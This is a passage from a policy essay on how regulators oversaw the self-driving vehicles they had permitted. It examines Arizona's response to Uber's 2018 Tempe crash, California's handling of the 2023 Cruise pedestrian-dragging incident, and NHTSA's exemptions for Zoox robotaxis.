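Uber stopped all its road tests the day after the crash. Ducey was defensive when 12 News asked him about the crash on Friday 23 March. "It's a tragedy," he said, "but we have tragedies every day on our roads". Later that day The New York Times reported that Uber's cars in Arizona were falling short of a target of 13 miles between driver interventions, whereas its rival Waymo's cars averaged 5,600. On Monday 26 March, Ducey suspended Uber's tests indefinitely, citing safety concerns and disturbing dashcam footage. In a letter to the company's chief executive,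 he said he expected public safety to be its top priority and called the crash "an unquestionable failure to comply with this expectation", as Korosec (2018) reported in *Uber’s Self-Driving Vehicle Tests Have Been Suspended by Arizona’s Governor*.

Theories about officials who protect their reputations predict roughly this sequence, in which an authority gets tough once a failure is public. But an innocent explanation is also plausible, because Arizona did not require Uber to report how often its drivers had to intervene. The governor may really have learned those figures from the newspaper.

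### What each inquiry asked and found

Investigators of a permitted AI system can ask whether it failed, whether anyone broke the rules, and whether permitting it was a mistake. In the Uber case, the answers varied considerably.

| Who examined the crash | Did the system fail? | Did the company or driver break the rules? | Was the permission a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor's office, 2018 | Blamed Uber for "an unquestionable failure" on safety | Suspended Uber's tests | No, its rules had "kept up" with the technology |
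| Tempe police, 2018 | Noted that the car did not alert its driver to hazards | The driver was probably watching a television show | Outside a criminal inquiry |
| Yavapai County prosecutors, 2019 | Recommended expert analysis of the crash video | Found no basis for criminal liability for Uber | Outside a criminal inquiry |
| NTSB, 2019 | Yes, it never identified Herzberg as a pedestrian | The driver was distracted and Uber supervised her poorly | Yes, the state's weak oversight contributed |
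| Maricopa County prosecutors, 2020–2023 | Not the basis of the charge | Charged the driver | Outside a criminal inquiry |

The police concentrated on Vasquez in their 318 pages of reports, which Gizmodo's *Uber Driver in Fatal Tempe Crash May Have Been Watching The Voice* describes. Officers obtained records from the streaming service Hulu and reviewed video clips from the car, in which they counted 204 times that she looked down. Her eyes were off the road for about 32% of the time the car was moving. The police concluded that the crash was "entirely avoidable" and that an attentive driver could have stopped about 43 feet short of Herzberg. Courthouse News' *Police* reported that Vasquez could face a charge of vehicular manslaughter.

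Tempe, whose police investigated the crash, had a small stake of its own in the findings. A decorative brick pattern on the median beside the crash site looked like a footpath, although signs prohibited crossing there. The city replaced the bricks with rocks after the crash. The NTSB described the change but did not list the bricks among the causes.

Apart from the NTSB, only the governor's office discussed the permission, in a press statement defending its own rules. The office told ABC15 that the 2015 order had required an operator behind the wheel of every autonomous vehicle, and that there was one in the Uber crash. The NTSB read the order more loosely and thought the person directing the car could be outside the car. Snell & Wilmer, however, took the order to require a driver in the car, so the governor's reading may have been sincere. On either reading, Uber had followed the rule and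 Herzberg still died. The governor's office used Uber's compliance to defend the rule, but it could as easily be a reason to doubt the rule.

Arizona had also set so few conditions on testing that Uber could hardly have violated any of them. Even an honest enforcement investigation into whether the company followed the state's testing rules would have found very little.

### How the prosecutors handled their conflict of interest

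The Maricopa County Attorney's Office was responsible for deciding on criminal charges. Soon after the police completed their investigation, the office asked another county to take the case. According to Dowd, in *Maricopa County Attorney's Office Hands Off Fatal Uber Case*, it did so because it had teamed up with Uber in a 2016 campaign against drink-driving and encouraged people to use the company's service. The governor had much closer ties to Uber, but he decided on its suspension himself.

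Yavapai County agreed to review the case only to decide whether to bring charges. Its county attorney, Sheila Polk, returned the case in March 2019 with a letter saying that her office had found no basis for criminal liability for Uber (Polk, 2019). She wrote that this removed the reason for Maricopa County's conflict, so Maricopa could review the case for further charges. That left Vasquez as the remaining potential defendant. Polk also thought the crash video probably did not show events accurately, and she recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

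Polk reasoned that Maricopa had a tie to Uber but none to Vasquez, so the tie stopped mattering once Uber was out of the case. But the two could not be judged separately, because Vasquez's share of the blame depended partly on what Uber had done. The company had put her in the car alone and seldom checked whether its drivers were watching the road. A prosecutor who wanted to protect Uber's reputation would have a reason to present the crash as the fault of one distracted employee.

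When the case ended in 2023, the two sides disagreed about responsibility for the crash. Vasquez's lawyer, Albert Jaynes Morrison, told the judge that Uber should share the blame because a crash was inevitable without a second employee in the car. The prosecutor said that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road.

Nothing suggests that the old campaign influenced Maricopa's decisions. The evidence against Vasquez was strong, and the office had a new head, Allister Adel, by the time it charged her. But Yavapai already had the file and could have prevented any doubt by also deciding whether to charge Vasquez.

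It is also hard to judge how well Yavapai examined the company. In her one-page letter, Polk mentioned "a very thorough review" but did not explain why Uber's conduct fell short of a crime. Her office made its decision eight months before the NTSB published its findings on Uber's safety practices. Those findings might not have changed the decision, because a company can run a dangerous test programme without committing a crime. But Polk did not list in the letter which of Uber's practices her office had considered.

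Maricopa County charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in August 2020, as CKOM reported, and she pleaded not guilty. Her lawyers said the show had been playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she looked at work messages on another phone, but the NTSB attributed her distraction to the personal phone. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber faced no criminal charges. It had settled with Herzberg's family less than two weeks after the crash, according to 12 News (2020).

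### What the NTSB found about Arizona

In the report it adopted in November 2019, the NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It found that Uber had contributed through poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of drivers and a lack of measures against automation complacency, people's tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. The other contributing factors it listed were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and the Arizona Department of Transportation's "insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing". The department took part in the investigation as a party, alongside Uber and Volvo, but the NTSB's board members adopted the findings.

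The board faulted Arizona for having no safety-focused process for approving tests at the time of the crash. It also faulted the state for not creating one in the twenty months since, during which other companies could go on testing as Uber had. It made two recommendations to the state:

1. Require developers to submit an application with a plan for managing the risks of crashes and inattentive drivers.
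2. Set up a task group of experts to evaluate each application before the state grants a permit.

The report does not estimate how much difference such a process would have made, but its account of Pennsylvania gives some idea. Under guidance that Pennsylvania issued after the crash, a company testing above 25 mph needs either a second person in the front of the car or a single driver with enhanced training. In Tempe, Uber was testing at up to 45 mph with one driver. An official reviewing that plan would have had an obvious reason to ask how the driver would stay alert. Even so, a review might not have saved Herzberg, and the NTSB acknowledged that no comprehensive study had measured whether such state rules improve safety.

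Meanwhile, in October 2018, Ducey ordered the creation of the Institute for Automated Mobility, led by representatives from the state's commerce agency, transportation department and universities. The institute was to do research, develop infrastructure for advancing the technology, and work with the state on policy recommendations about how automated vehicles should operate. The Arizona 100 reported plans for an enclosed 2.1-mile track where companies could repeat scenarios too dangerous for public roads.

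Such a track could well make testing safer. But a commerce agency's main job is to bring business to the state, and the order gave it a leading role in advising on the rules for an industry the governor was trying to attract. The NTSB wanted experts to examine each company's plans before it could test. It described the institute in its report and still concluded that Arizona had not changed its testing requirements.

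### The case for Arizona

The state suspended Uber eight days after the crash, before any of the inquiries had finished. Governor Ducey had recruited the company in person, so the suspension is hard to explain as simple favouritism. However, Uber had already taken its cars off the road, so the main effect was that Ducey, rather than Uber, would decide when they could return. The suspension also treated the crash as one company's failure, since Waymo and the others could continue operating freely, according to Phoenix New Times.

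Federal rules were also limited. NHTSA, the federal vehicle-safety regulator, had no safety standards for automated driving systems. It invited developers to publish their own safety assessments but did not evaluate them. Only 16 developers had submitted one by November 2019, while 62 held testing permits in California. The NTSB criticised NHTSA for this and recommended that it make the assessments mandatory and review them. NHTSA (2020) declined to require them because, it said, developers had not agreed on how to evaluate such information. Arizona was not unusual among the states, since 21 had no rules on automated vehicle testing in June 2019.

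The gap in federal rules helps explain why Arizona had no review process before the crash, but not why it still had none afterwards. Pennsylvania faced the same gap and had no guidance while Uber was testing in Pittsburgh. It published guidance in July 2018, four months after the crash, and its officials told the NTSB that the Tempe crash had significantly influenced them. Pennsylvania did not require companies to apply for a permit, but all six that tested there applied, and the state asked each for more information before approving its application.

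A harder explanation to rule out is that Ducey simply believed in light regulation. Phoenix New Times made a version of his case, arguing that a crackdown could hurt Arizona while driving the problem elsewhere. A governor who held that view and had no ties to Uber might also have left the rules alone, so Arizona's inaction is weak evidence that a conflict of interest influenced the state. The press statement is somewhat better evidence because the governor's office used it to declare its own rules adequate long before the NTSB reported.

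### Arizona's rules today

Both of the NTSB's recommendations to Arizona appear to remain open. The agency's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* gives closing dates for its recommendations to Uber and to the national association of motor vehicle administrators, but none for the two to Arizona.

A 2020 bill, the Arizona Legislature's *HB 2340*, would have required the transportation director to develop standards for testing automated vehicles, but it does not appear in the state's timeline of automated vehicle laws, the Arizona Department of Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating in the State of Arizona*. The timeline does include a 2021 act that wrote much of Ducey's March 2018 order into law. The Arizona House of Representatives' *HB 2813* records votes of 59 to 0 in the House and 26 to 1 in the Senate, so by then support for the governor's approach extended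 well beyond his office.

Under the Arizona Legislature's *28-9702. Operation of autonomous vehicles*, a company may run an automated driving system on public roads if a licensed driver in the car can take over. For a driverless car, the company must submit a plan for how police should interact with the vehicle and a written statement much like the one in the 2018 order. Companies that test with a driver now also file a form affirming that they comply with the law. Tesla filed its self-certification on 19 September 2025 and won approval that month, according to ABC15's *Tesla gains ADOT approval to test autonomous vehicles in Arizona* (2025). A company's own assurance falls well short of the expert review that the NTSB recommended.

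The oversight committee has become an informal group called the Connected and Automated Vehicle Team, which has no fixed membership. It usually holds monthly discussions but does not decide on applications, a transportation department spokesman said in Phoenix New Times' *Phoenix may get Tesla robotaxis an expert calls ‘completely defective’*.

Suspending a company quickly has also become harder for the department. It can now restrict an automated vehicle for safety reasons only through the procedure in Justia's *28-9708. Enforcement* (2025), except in cases of missing paperwork and for some commercial vehicles.

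1. If evidence indicates that a vehicle is probably in unsafe mechanical condition and likely to endanger people, the department may ask the company for information.
2. After considering the response, it may send a notice that it intends to suspend the vehicle's registration or restrict its operation.
3. The company can avoid this by certifying, within a set time, that it has corrected the problem and explaining how.
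4. The department can impose the suspension only if the company fails to do so or the certification proves inaccurate, and must lift it once the company supplies a proper one.

A company can also dispute the finding at a hearing and then in court. The Goldwater Institute, an Arizona think tank that supports the law, considers these limits on the department an advantage because they give companies regulatory certainty.

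## California and the Cruise robotaxi case

Arizona let Uber test its cars without a permit, but California requires companies to hold two permits before charging for rides in driverless cars. On 10 August 2023, the state allowed Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, to sell these rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Less than eight weeks later, a Cruise car dragged an injured woman about 20 feet along a city street. Both agencies that had issued Cruise's permits then investigated the company.

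### Two permits

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether driverless cars can operate safely on public roads. It also approves each company's operational design domain, which sets the areas, hours, speeds and weather in which the cars may drive. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates utilities and passenger carriers, and a company needs its permission to carry paying passengers. Applicants must already hold the DMV's permit and must submit a passenger safety plan, which covers matters such as how riders will find the right car and what the company will do about hostile people outside it.

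State law gives the CPUC a duty to promote "carrier and public safety", which covers more than passengers. But the CPUC wrote in its *Resolution Approving Authorization for Cruise LLC's Expanded Service* (2023) that the DMV had authority over the cars' technical ability to drive safely, so it declined to change the hours or area the DMV had approved, or to limit the number of cars. When Los Angeles asked for more local control, the CPUC answered that cities could already enforce the traffic laws. San Francisco complained that it lacked the tools to enforce them against driverless cars. The DMV could leave fares and passenger pick-ups to the CPUC, but in the Cruise case the CPUC deferred to the DMV more than the DMV deferred to it.

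Both agencies had shown some sympathy for the industry. One of the CPUC's four goals for its programme was to expand the benefits of automated vehicles to all Californians. In 2021, when someone filed a public records request for Waymo's crash data, the DMV invited Waymo to seek an injunction against releasing the full reports, according to the Los Angeles Times (2023). This was much weaker support than Governor Ducey's personal recruitment of Uber.

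### The vote of August 2023

Cruise could already run driverless cars all over San Francisco at any hour, but it could charge for rides only in part of the city between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares*, a commentary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, pointed out that the main change was therefore the right to collect fares. But a company that can charge has more reason to add cars. In July, when Cruise had permission for about 300 cars, its chief executive had said the city could handle several thousand.

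The city wanted the CPUC to approve any expansion in steps and to collect better data first. In its request for a rehearing, San Francisco (2023) said it had logged almost 600 incidents involving driverless cars between June 2022 and June 2023, such as sudden stops that blocked traffic. The fire department had written 55 reports of cars getting in its way, for example by obstructing fire stations or driving into emergency scenes. Cruise told the commissioners that it took 14 minutes on average to retrieve a stranded car. The fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, told them that a fire can double in size in one minute.

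The CPUC called the city's reports "anecdotes" and said they were not robust enough to change its findings. It also rejected the city's estimate that Cruise's cars had more injury crashes than human drivers, because the city had extrapolated from four crashes in about 790,000 miles. A human safety driver was on board in three of the four. The CPUC's criticism of the estimate was fair, since four crashes are too few to establish a rate.

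But the CPUC relied on equally thin data when it concluded that Cruise had "a good safety record". It wrote that none of the reported incidents had caused bodily harm, but its appendix describes a June 2022 crash between a driverless Cruise car and a speeding Prius, after which people from both vehicles were treated for allegedly minor injuries. The CPUC may have left that crash out because it fell under a different permit. The CPUC was also partly responsible for the shortage of data, because it did not require companies to report unplanned stops. It had proposed new reporting rules in May 2023 but voted on the expansion before finishing them.

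The commissioners approved the expansion 3 to 1 after six and a half hours of public comment, with a fifth member absent. Genevieve Shiroma voted against it. Mission Local (2023) reported that she wanted Cruise and Waymo to explain how they would stop their cars from interfering at emergency scenes, and that she asked her colleagues to wait until 1 November.

On 17 August a Cruise car failed to yield to a fire department vehicle with its lights and sirens on, and the two collided. The DMV soon required Cruise to halve its operations in the city after two high-profile crashes in one week. The DMV was thus willing to restrict Cruise before the October crash.

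### A commissioner who had worked for Cruise

John Reynolds cast one of the three votes in favour. He had worked at the CPUC from 2013, including as Shiroma's interim chief of staff, before becoming managing counsel at Cruise in 2019, according to his official CPUC biography. Governor Gavin Newsom appointed him to the commission in December 2021. Reynolds recused himself from votes on automated vehicles for one year, then began taking part in them.

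Reynolds said that he was using his "familiarity with this emerging technology" to make decisions. Bob Stern, who co-wrote California's Political Reform Act, told Mission Local that Reynolds was legally free to vote because the ban on his voting lasted only a year. Reynolds accused opponents of relying on anecdotal data, but he conceded in a CPUC press release (2023) that the data to compare driverless cars with human drivers did not yet exist.

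Six days before the vote, Kloczko (2023), writing for the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, told the commission that Reynolds must recuse himself, as Reynolds had done the year before. After the crash, the Teamsters union, which represents many drivers, demanded that Reynolds resign. Its officials argued that he had almost certainly known as an insider that Cruise put profits before safety, but offered no evidence.

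His defence relies on the argument that people close to an industry understand it best. That argument is weaker in his case because lawyers generally have to keep a former client's secrets, so he may have been unable to share the most useful things he knew about Cruise with his colleagues. The one-year limit is somewhat arbitrary, since nothing about his relationship with Cruise changed when it expired. If he had recused himself in August, the vote would have been 2 to 1.

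In February 2026, Newsom promoted Reynolds to president of the California Public Utilities Commission (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom names new California Public Utilities Commission President*, 2026), and Reynolds took over on 9 March. He now leads an agency that both permits robotaxi services and penalises the companies that run them.

### What Cruise told officials after the crash

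At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian near Fifth and Market streets and knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman still underneath, and moved about 20 feet at up to 7 mph before stopping again.

Officials recorded what they knew and when in three documents: the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the CPUC's *Joint Assigned Commissioner’s and Assigned Administrative Law Judge’s Ruling* (2023), and the *Declaration of Ashlyn Kong in Support of Order to Show Cause* (Kong, 2023), a sworn statement by the CPUC's lead analyst on automated vehicles.

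| Date in October 2023 | DMV | CPUC |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Watches a video that ends when the car first stops | Hears by phone that the car stopped immediately |
| 5 | | Asks Cruise for information and video |
| 11 | Tells CPUC staff it is seeking a longer video | Learns that a longer video may exist |
| 13 | Receives the full video | |
| 18 | | Asks whether there is anything else relevant; Cruise promises a video but does not mention the dragging |
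| 19 | | Receives the full video |
| 24 | Suspends Cruise's driverless permits | Its own permission for Cruise is automatically suspended |

The DMV wrote that it learned of the dragging only from another government agency. On the day of the suspension, Cruise said in a blog post that it had "proactively shared information", including the full video, with the DMV, the CPUC and NHTSA. Kong swore that this was inaccurate, because the CPUC had received the video only after requesting it.

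Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and published the firm's findings in January 2024. By Cruise's account of the report, its staff had played, or tried to play, the full 45-second video at briefings on 3 October, but transmission problems kept officials from seeing the dragging clearly or at all. The staff never mentioned the dragging aloud. NPR's *GM's driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024) reported that the lawyers blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Luu notes in a detailed summary of the report that executives were preoccupied with correcting the media's false impression that their car had caused the accident.

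The lawyers did not find that Cruise intended to deceive anyone, according to SiliconANGLE's *No intentional deception found in Cruise's handling of October accident* (2024). Cruise paid for the report, according to Welch's *GM admits to 'numerous' failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle* (2024), so the report's criticisms of Cruise's managers are more convincing than its finding about their intentions. A bad video connection also can't explain the phone call to Kong, in which a Cruise manager described the first stop and left out what came next.

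### Suspension and penalties

The DMV said it suspended Cruise's deployment permit mainly because the cars were not safe for the public and the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise had to stop commercial operations until it showed that it had corrected the problems. It could request a hearing, but the suspension would stay in force in the meantime.

On 1 December the CPUC ordered Cruise to explain why it should not be penalised for withholding information for 15 days and for claiming to have shared it proactively. Cruise offered $75,000, while press reports put the possible fine at about $1.5 million, according to Fortune (2024). The larger figure matches a penalty of $100,000 a day, the most the CPUC could impose for each offence under one of the laws it cited. A CPUC judge asked Cruise to justify its offer and suggested $112,500, or $7,500 a day.

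Cruise raised its offer to that amount, and a presiding officer accepted the modified settlement on 20 June (CPUC, 2024). Claims Journal (2024) reported that the commission called the amount the maximum. It was the maximum under the law on passenger carriers, but not under the more general law the CPUC had also cited in its December order. Cruise also had to send reports on its California collisions to the CPUC and NHTSA.

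The federal penalties were larger. Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million in a September 2024 consent order with NHTSA for failing to report the crash fully. In November it admitted to the Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence the federal investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 fine. That admission is hard to reconcile with the law firm's finding about intent.

### Whether anyone examined the permission

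No inquiry after the crash appears to have examined whether the CPUC should have approved the August expansion. The CPUC listed six issues for Cruise to address, all concerning what Cruise had disclosed or how to punish the company. The law firm examined its client's conduct, and the federal penalties were for false or incomplete reporting.

San Francisco came closest to getting a review of the CPUC's decision. It asked the commission for a rehearing in September 2023, three weeks before the crash, and sued it in a state appeals court that December, according to the Washington Examiner's *San Francisco sues California commission for allowing self-driving vehicle expansion* (2024). The court ruled in January 2025 on Waymo's permit, which the CPUC had granted at the same August meeting as Cruise's.

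The judges upheld Waymo's permit under a lenient test. Perkins Coie's *CPUC Did Not Abuse its Discretion* explains that they would overturn a CPUC decision only if "no reasonable person could reach the conclusions it did". They found it reasonable for the CPUC to focus on passengers and rely on the DMV for road safety, because the DMV knew far more about the subject. The ruling therefore makes the DMV's review of the cars more important, but the court was not asked to rule on that review.

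The DMV faced more awkward questions about its own decisions. It said in its suspension order that Cruise's cars "may lack the ability to respond in a safe and appropriate manner" when a pedestrian is involved in an incident. If so, they probably also lacked that ability when the DMV approved them for the whole city at all hours. The DMV did not explain in the order what it had checked before that approval.

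It also does not discuss the state's own rules. In its blog post, Cruise said that California required its cars to reach a "minimal risk condition" after a collision, and that pulling over was one way to do so. Stopping immediately also met the requirement, so the rule did not force the car to move. But an independent investigator would probably have asked whether the rule encouraged companies to program cars to clear the road before checking underneath them.

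### Two readings of the response

The agencies' treatment of Cruise suggests that they were not simply trying to protect it. The DMV suspended the company 22 days after the crash and 11 days after receiving the full video, and the CPUC pressed for more than Cruise first offered.

Theories about reputation predict that a regulator will be tough once a failure is public, so the DMV's suspension of Cruise doesn't rule out a conflict of interest. The crash had been in the news since 3 October, and at least one other agency knew about the dragging, so the DMV could hardly have kept it secret even if it had wanted to.

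Because Cruise had misled both agencies, they also had a reason to look only at the company. They could treat the failure as dishonesty by Cruise, with themselves as the victims, and avoid discussing the permits they had issued. Cruise's silence in October delayed the investigation, but it can't explain the August vote or the DMV's earlier approval of the cars.

The narrow scope may have innocent explanations. The CPUC used an order to show cause, which makes a company answer allegations and is poorly suited to examining the commission itself. Shiroma, who signed the order along with a judge, was the only commissioner to vote against the expansion, so she had no approval of her own to defend. The August vote may also have had little to do with the crash. Cruise could already have run the same car on the same street at 9:30 p.m. without charging fares, and the city had mostly warned about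 blocked streets and emergency crews, not about a car dragging a pedestrian.

These explanations fit the CPUC better than the DMV, which had approved exactly the ability that failed. Even so, self-protection is only one possible reason for the DMV's silence, because a suspension order, too, is directed at a company. The NTSB's report on the Tempe crash showed that Arizona's oversight was relevant, but there appears to be no comparable independent report on California's permits for Cruise.

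### California's rules since the crash

Companies still need both permits for paid driverless rides. The CPUC has filled part of the gap in its data. Its *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* adopted, with changes, the proposal pending at the time of the August vote. It requires companies to report collisions and "stoppage events", so cities no longer have to rely only on their own logs to show that cars are blocking the streets. The DMV was also revising its testing and deployment regulations through 2025, and the SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, commented on three successive drafts.

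These reports go to the agencies that issue the permits. A city that thinks the CPUC approved a service carelessly can ask the commission to rehear its own decision. Los Angeles did this over a later Waymo expansion, arguing partly that the CPUC should have waited for the result of a NHTSA investigation. The CPUC refused the request.

The CPUC can examine its rules more broadly through a rulemaking, in which companies, cities and others submit evidence before the commission changes the rules. It now has one under way on driverless passenger services. After power outages began in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, the judge overseeing the rulemaking asked the parties how stalled driverless cars had affected police, firefighters and other emergency workers, according to the SFMTA (2026). The city replied in January that it was still analysing the outages, including the cars' failures, and offered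 to share the results with the commission.

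## A US regulator that exempts driverless vehicles and investigates them

California decided where Cruise could drive and whether it could charge passengers, but NHTSA, the federal vehicle-safety regulator, regulated the design of the cars. Since August 2025, NHTSA has exempted American-built robotaxis with no steering wheel or pedals, so it now polices vehicles that are on the road only because it exempted them.

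### How the federal system works

NHTSA publishes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover brakes, mirrors, lights and much else, and each manufacturer certifies that its own vehicles comply. This self-certification is the normal procedure, as Stan (2026) points out in *Zoox asked NHTSA for permission and got it*. NHTSA does not approve each new model before it goes on sale, as a regulator must under type approval.

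NHTSA checks vehicles once they are on the road. It opens compliance investigations to determine whether a vehicle meets the written standards, and defect investigations to determine whether it is dangerous, which it can be even if it meets all of them. Defect investigations matter more for driving software because the federal standards still don't cover it. For example, a robotaxi that passes a stopped school bus may comply with every NHTSA standard.

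Federal law forbids companies to make or sell vehicles that don't meet safety standards, but it lets the transportation secretary grant exemptions. The secretary has delegated that power to NHTSA. Two kinds matter for robotaxis: a demonstration exemption lets a company show or test vehicles on public roads, and a commercial exemption lets it deploy a limited number for business. NHTSA asks for public comments before deciding whether to grant a commercial exemption.

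For years NHTSA gave demonstration exemptions only to imported vehicles. From 2016 through 2024 it exempted 347 automated vehicles for 295 projects in 31 states. In April 2025 it opened the programme to vehicles built in the United States. That August it exempted its first American company, Zoox, while it was still writing permanent procedures for these vehicles. In the exemption letter, NHTSA (2025) argued that the wording of the statute was a sufficient basis for acting before the procedures were finished. An inquiry into the exemption would therefore have to consider NHTSA's reading of the law as well as its judgment of the vehicle.

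### A department that wants driverless cars to succeed

The Transportation Department is open about its promotional mandate. When NHTSA announced the Zoox exemption, it credited the expanded programme with "successfully promoting U.S. technology and safety". Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy added that America, not China, would drive the future of self-driving cars, and the agency's chief counsel promised innovators a speedy review. Such language is common in press releases, but NHTSA also wrote in the exemption letter, a legal document, that such exemptions "promote the rapid development of ADS technology" (automated driving systems).

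The department went further in July 2026, announcing in NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* that Duffy "has directed NHTSA" to make five policy changes, the first of which was to let Zoox deploy its robotaxis commercially. Four months earlier, NHTSA (2026) had told the public in its request for comments that it would decide on the merits of Zoox's application after considering the comments it received.

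Both accounts could be true. NHTSA's staff may have judged the application on its merits, and the press office may then have credited the secretary. The direction was not necessarily improper, since the exemption power legally belongs to the secretary. But NHTSA is part of the secretary's department, and the secretary serves the president, so the agency has little independence from the White House on a policy that the secretary and the president both support. If an exempted Zoox car hurt someone, NHTSA's investigators would be examining a decision that the secretary had publicly ordered.

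The department's best defence is that promoting driverless cars may also make roads safer. If the cars turn out to be safer than human drivers, every year of delay means more deaths, and an agency that cares about safety should want them on the road soon. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, called the July programme a balanced approach that included "strong enforcement oversight". An official who sincerely believes that driverless cars will save lives could still be slow to treat a failure as a reason to question an exemption.

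### Zoox before the exemption

Amazon-owned Zoox makes a four-passenger vehicle that drives equally well in either direction. In July 2022 it announced that it had certified the vehicle as meeting every applicable standard. In closing the case, NHTSA (2025) called the company "an outlier in the industry" for certifying such a vehicle itself instead of seeking an exemption.

NHTSA was suspicious from the start, because publicly available material about the vehicle suggested that it might break some standards. The investigation then went through these steps:

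1. On 6 September 2022, NHTSA sent Zoox a special order, a formal demand for answers, about the basis for its certification. Zoox replied two months later.
2. On 3 March 2023, NHTSA opened an audit query, its name for an investigation of how a company certified a vehicle. Its staff later inspected two of the vehicles in person.
3. In December 2024, it gave Zoox an inspection report that listed "multiple apparent noncompliances".
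4. On 5 June 2025, after discussions with the agency, Zoox asked for a demonstration exemption.
5. On 4 August 2025, NHTSA granted it and closed the investigation, which covered 64 vehicles.

The exemption covered all of those vehicles except some 2023 models that Zoox had taken off public roads. As a condition, the company had to remove or cover every statement that its vehicles met all the standards.

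NHTSA took 21 months to produce an inspection report after opening the audit query, but only 60 days to grant the exemption after Zoox asked for it. Duffy's programme can't explain the 21-month wait for the report, which happened before the Trump administration took office, but it may well explain the quick exemption. Before April 2025, Zoox wasn't eligible for this kind of exemption because it builds its vehicles in the United States.

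### A cure for the violation, or a way to avoid ruling on it

An exemption is the legal remedy for a vehicle that doesn't meet the standards. Many of the standards assume a human driver. Mirrors, for example, are of little use in a car that nobody drives. On this reading, the investigation succeeded. NHTSA found the problems, and Zoox stopped claiming that its vehicles complied and accepted federal conditions that it had avoided by certifying them itself.

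Those conditions are fairly demanding. There are 28 in the letter, and under them Zoox:

- could not charge fares, and could run no more than 50 vehicles at a time until it had reported on a full month of operation and met NHTSA to discuss it;
- had to keep to listed routes and speeds, with a trained remote assistant always on duty;
- had to report crashes and injuries within one business day, and other risky events, such as a car stuck in a traffic lane for more than two minutes, within five;
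- had to send monthly reports of events such as hard braking, lost connections and unplanned shutdowns of the driving system, and keep video of them for four months.

NHTSA could also change, suspend or revoke the permission at its discretion. Such detailed records would be useful to an outside investigator after a crash.

On the less favourable reading, NHTSA showed other companies that they could certify vehicles first and apply for an exemption later if the agency objected. It closed the case without ruling on whether Zoox had broken the law when it certified the vehicles, and its closing document mentioned no penalty. NHTSA also announced the exemption and the end of the investigation in the same celebratory press release, which made the outcome look like an achievement of the secretary's programme.

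Self-review did not influence the closure, because NHTSA had not yet permitted anything. Critics can allege at most that the promotional mandate influenced it. The self-review problem began on 4 August 2025, when NHTSA gave a permission that it might later have to criticise.

NHTSA divides the work among its staff. Its Office of Defects Investigation handled the audit query, and a different official, David Hines, signed the notice of Zoox's later commercial application. The Administrative Procedure Act relies on a similar division. But Zoox has to send its first notice of a crash to the exemption programme's email address, so the first officials to hear of a failure may be the ones who permitted the vehicle. Zoox must also file separate crash reports under a standing federal order, so the programme could not easily keep a serious crash secret.

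NHTSA withheld parts of the letter from the public copy, which makes it harder for outsiders to check the agency's work. The withheld parts include all of the eighth condition and the name of a measure that Zoox had to supply before running more than 50 vehicles.

### The commercial exemption and the smoke recall

Zoox next applied to run a paid service. The public had until 10 April 2026 to comment, and NHTSA announced its approval on 30 July. The exemption runs from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028 and allows up to 2,500 vehicles a year. Zoox planned to begin charging fares in Las Vegas in August, as Vimal (2026) reported.

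The exemption covers parts of eight standards, including those on brakes, rear visibility, windows and the protection of occupants in a crash. To grant it, NHTSA (2026) had to find that the Zoox vehicle was at least as safe overall as one that met every standard. That finding commits the agency more than the demonstration exemption did. If a later investigator concluded that the unusual brakes or the missing mirrors had contributed to a death, it would cast doubt on NHTSA's published finding.

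NHTSA will also issue what it calls Operational Authorizations, which it can update and widen as the technology matures. According to the law firm Baker Donelson, a company can start deploying at once under a first authorization and ask for changes later. This is sensible for a product whose software changes every few weeks, and it lets NHTSA respond to problems without withdrawing permission entirely. But NHTSA will also make a series of decisions about Zoox, each of which it would have to defend if something went wrong.

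On 20 June 2026, a Zoox vehicle apparently drove into an emergency scene obscured by smoke from a fire, according to *Zoox Recalls Autonomous Taxis After One Drives Into Active Smoke and Fire Scene* (Barmann, 2026). Zoox voluntarily recalled its fleet in early July to correct the software. The recall covered 105 vehicles on public roads, TTNews' *Amazon's Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis* reported, and Zoox continued to operate and test. NHTSA approved Zoox's commercial exemption later that month and did not mention the recall in its press release.

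A year earlier, the thirteenth condition of NHTSA's 2025 letter had barred Zoox from operating the vehicles in "heavy fog, haze, or smoke". A vehicle could depart from the conditions briefly to react safely to something unexpected. If the car at the fire was operating under the same terms, an enforcement investigator would ask whether Zoox had broken them. Someone reviewing the permission would ask how NHTSA expected a driverless car to recognise heavy smoke, and whether the agency had checked that the car could do so before relying on the condition.

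NHTSA gave Zoox permission for up to 5,000 more cars within about six weeks of a Zoox car driving into a hazard that the agency had specifically tried to rule out. A voluntary recall is the usual response to a software fault, and one such incident would not normally justify refusing an application. NHTSA may also have considered the incident when it designed the closer oversight in the new exemption.

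### Tesla's Cybercab

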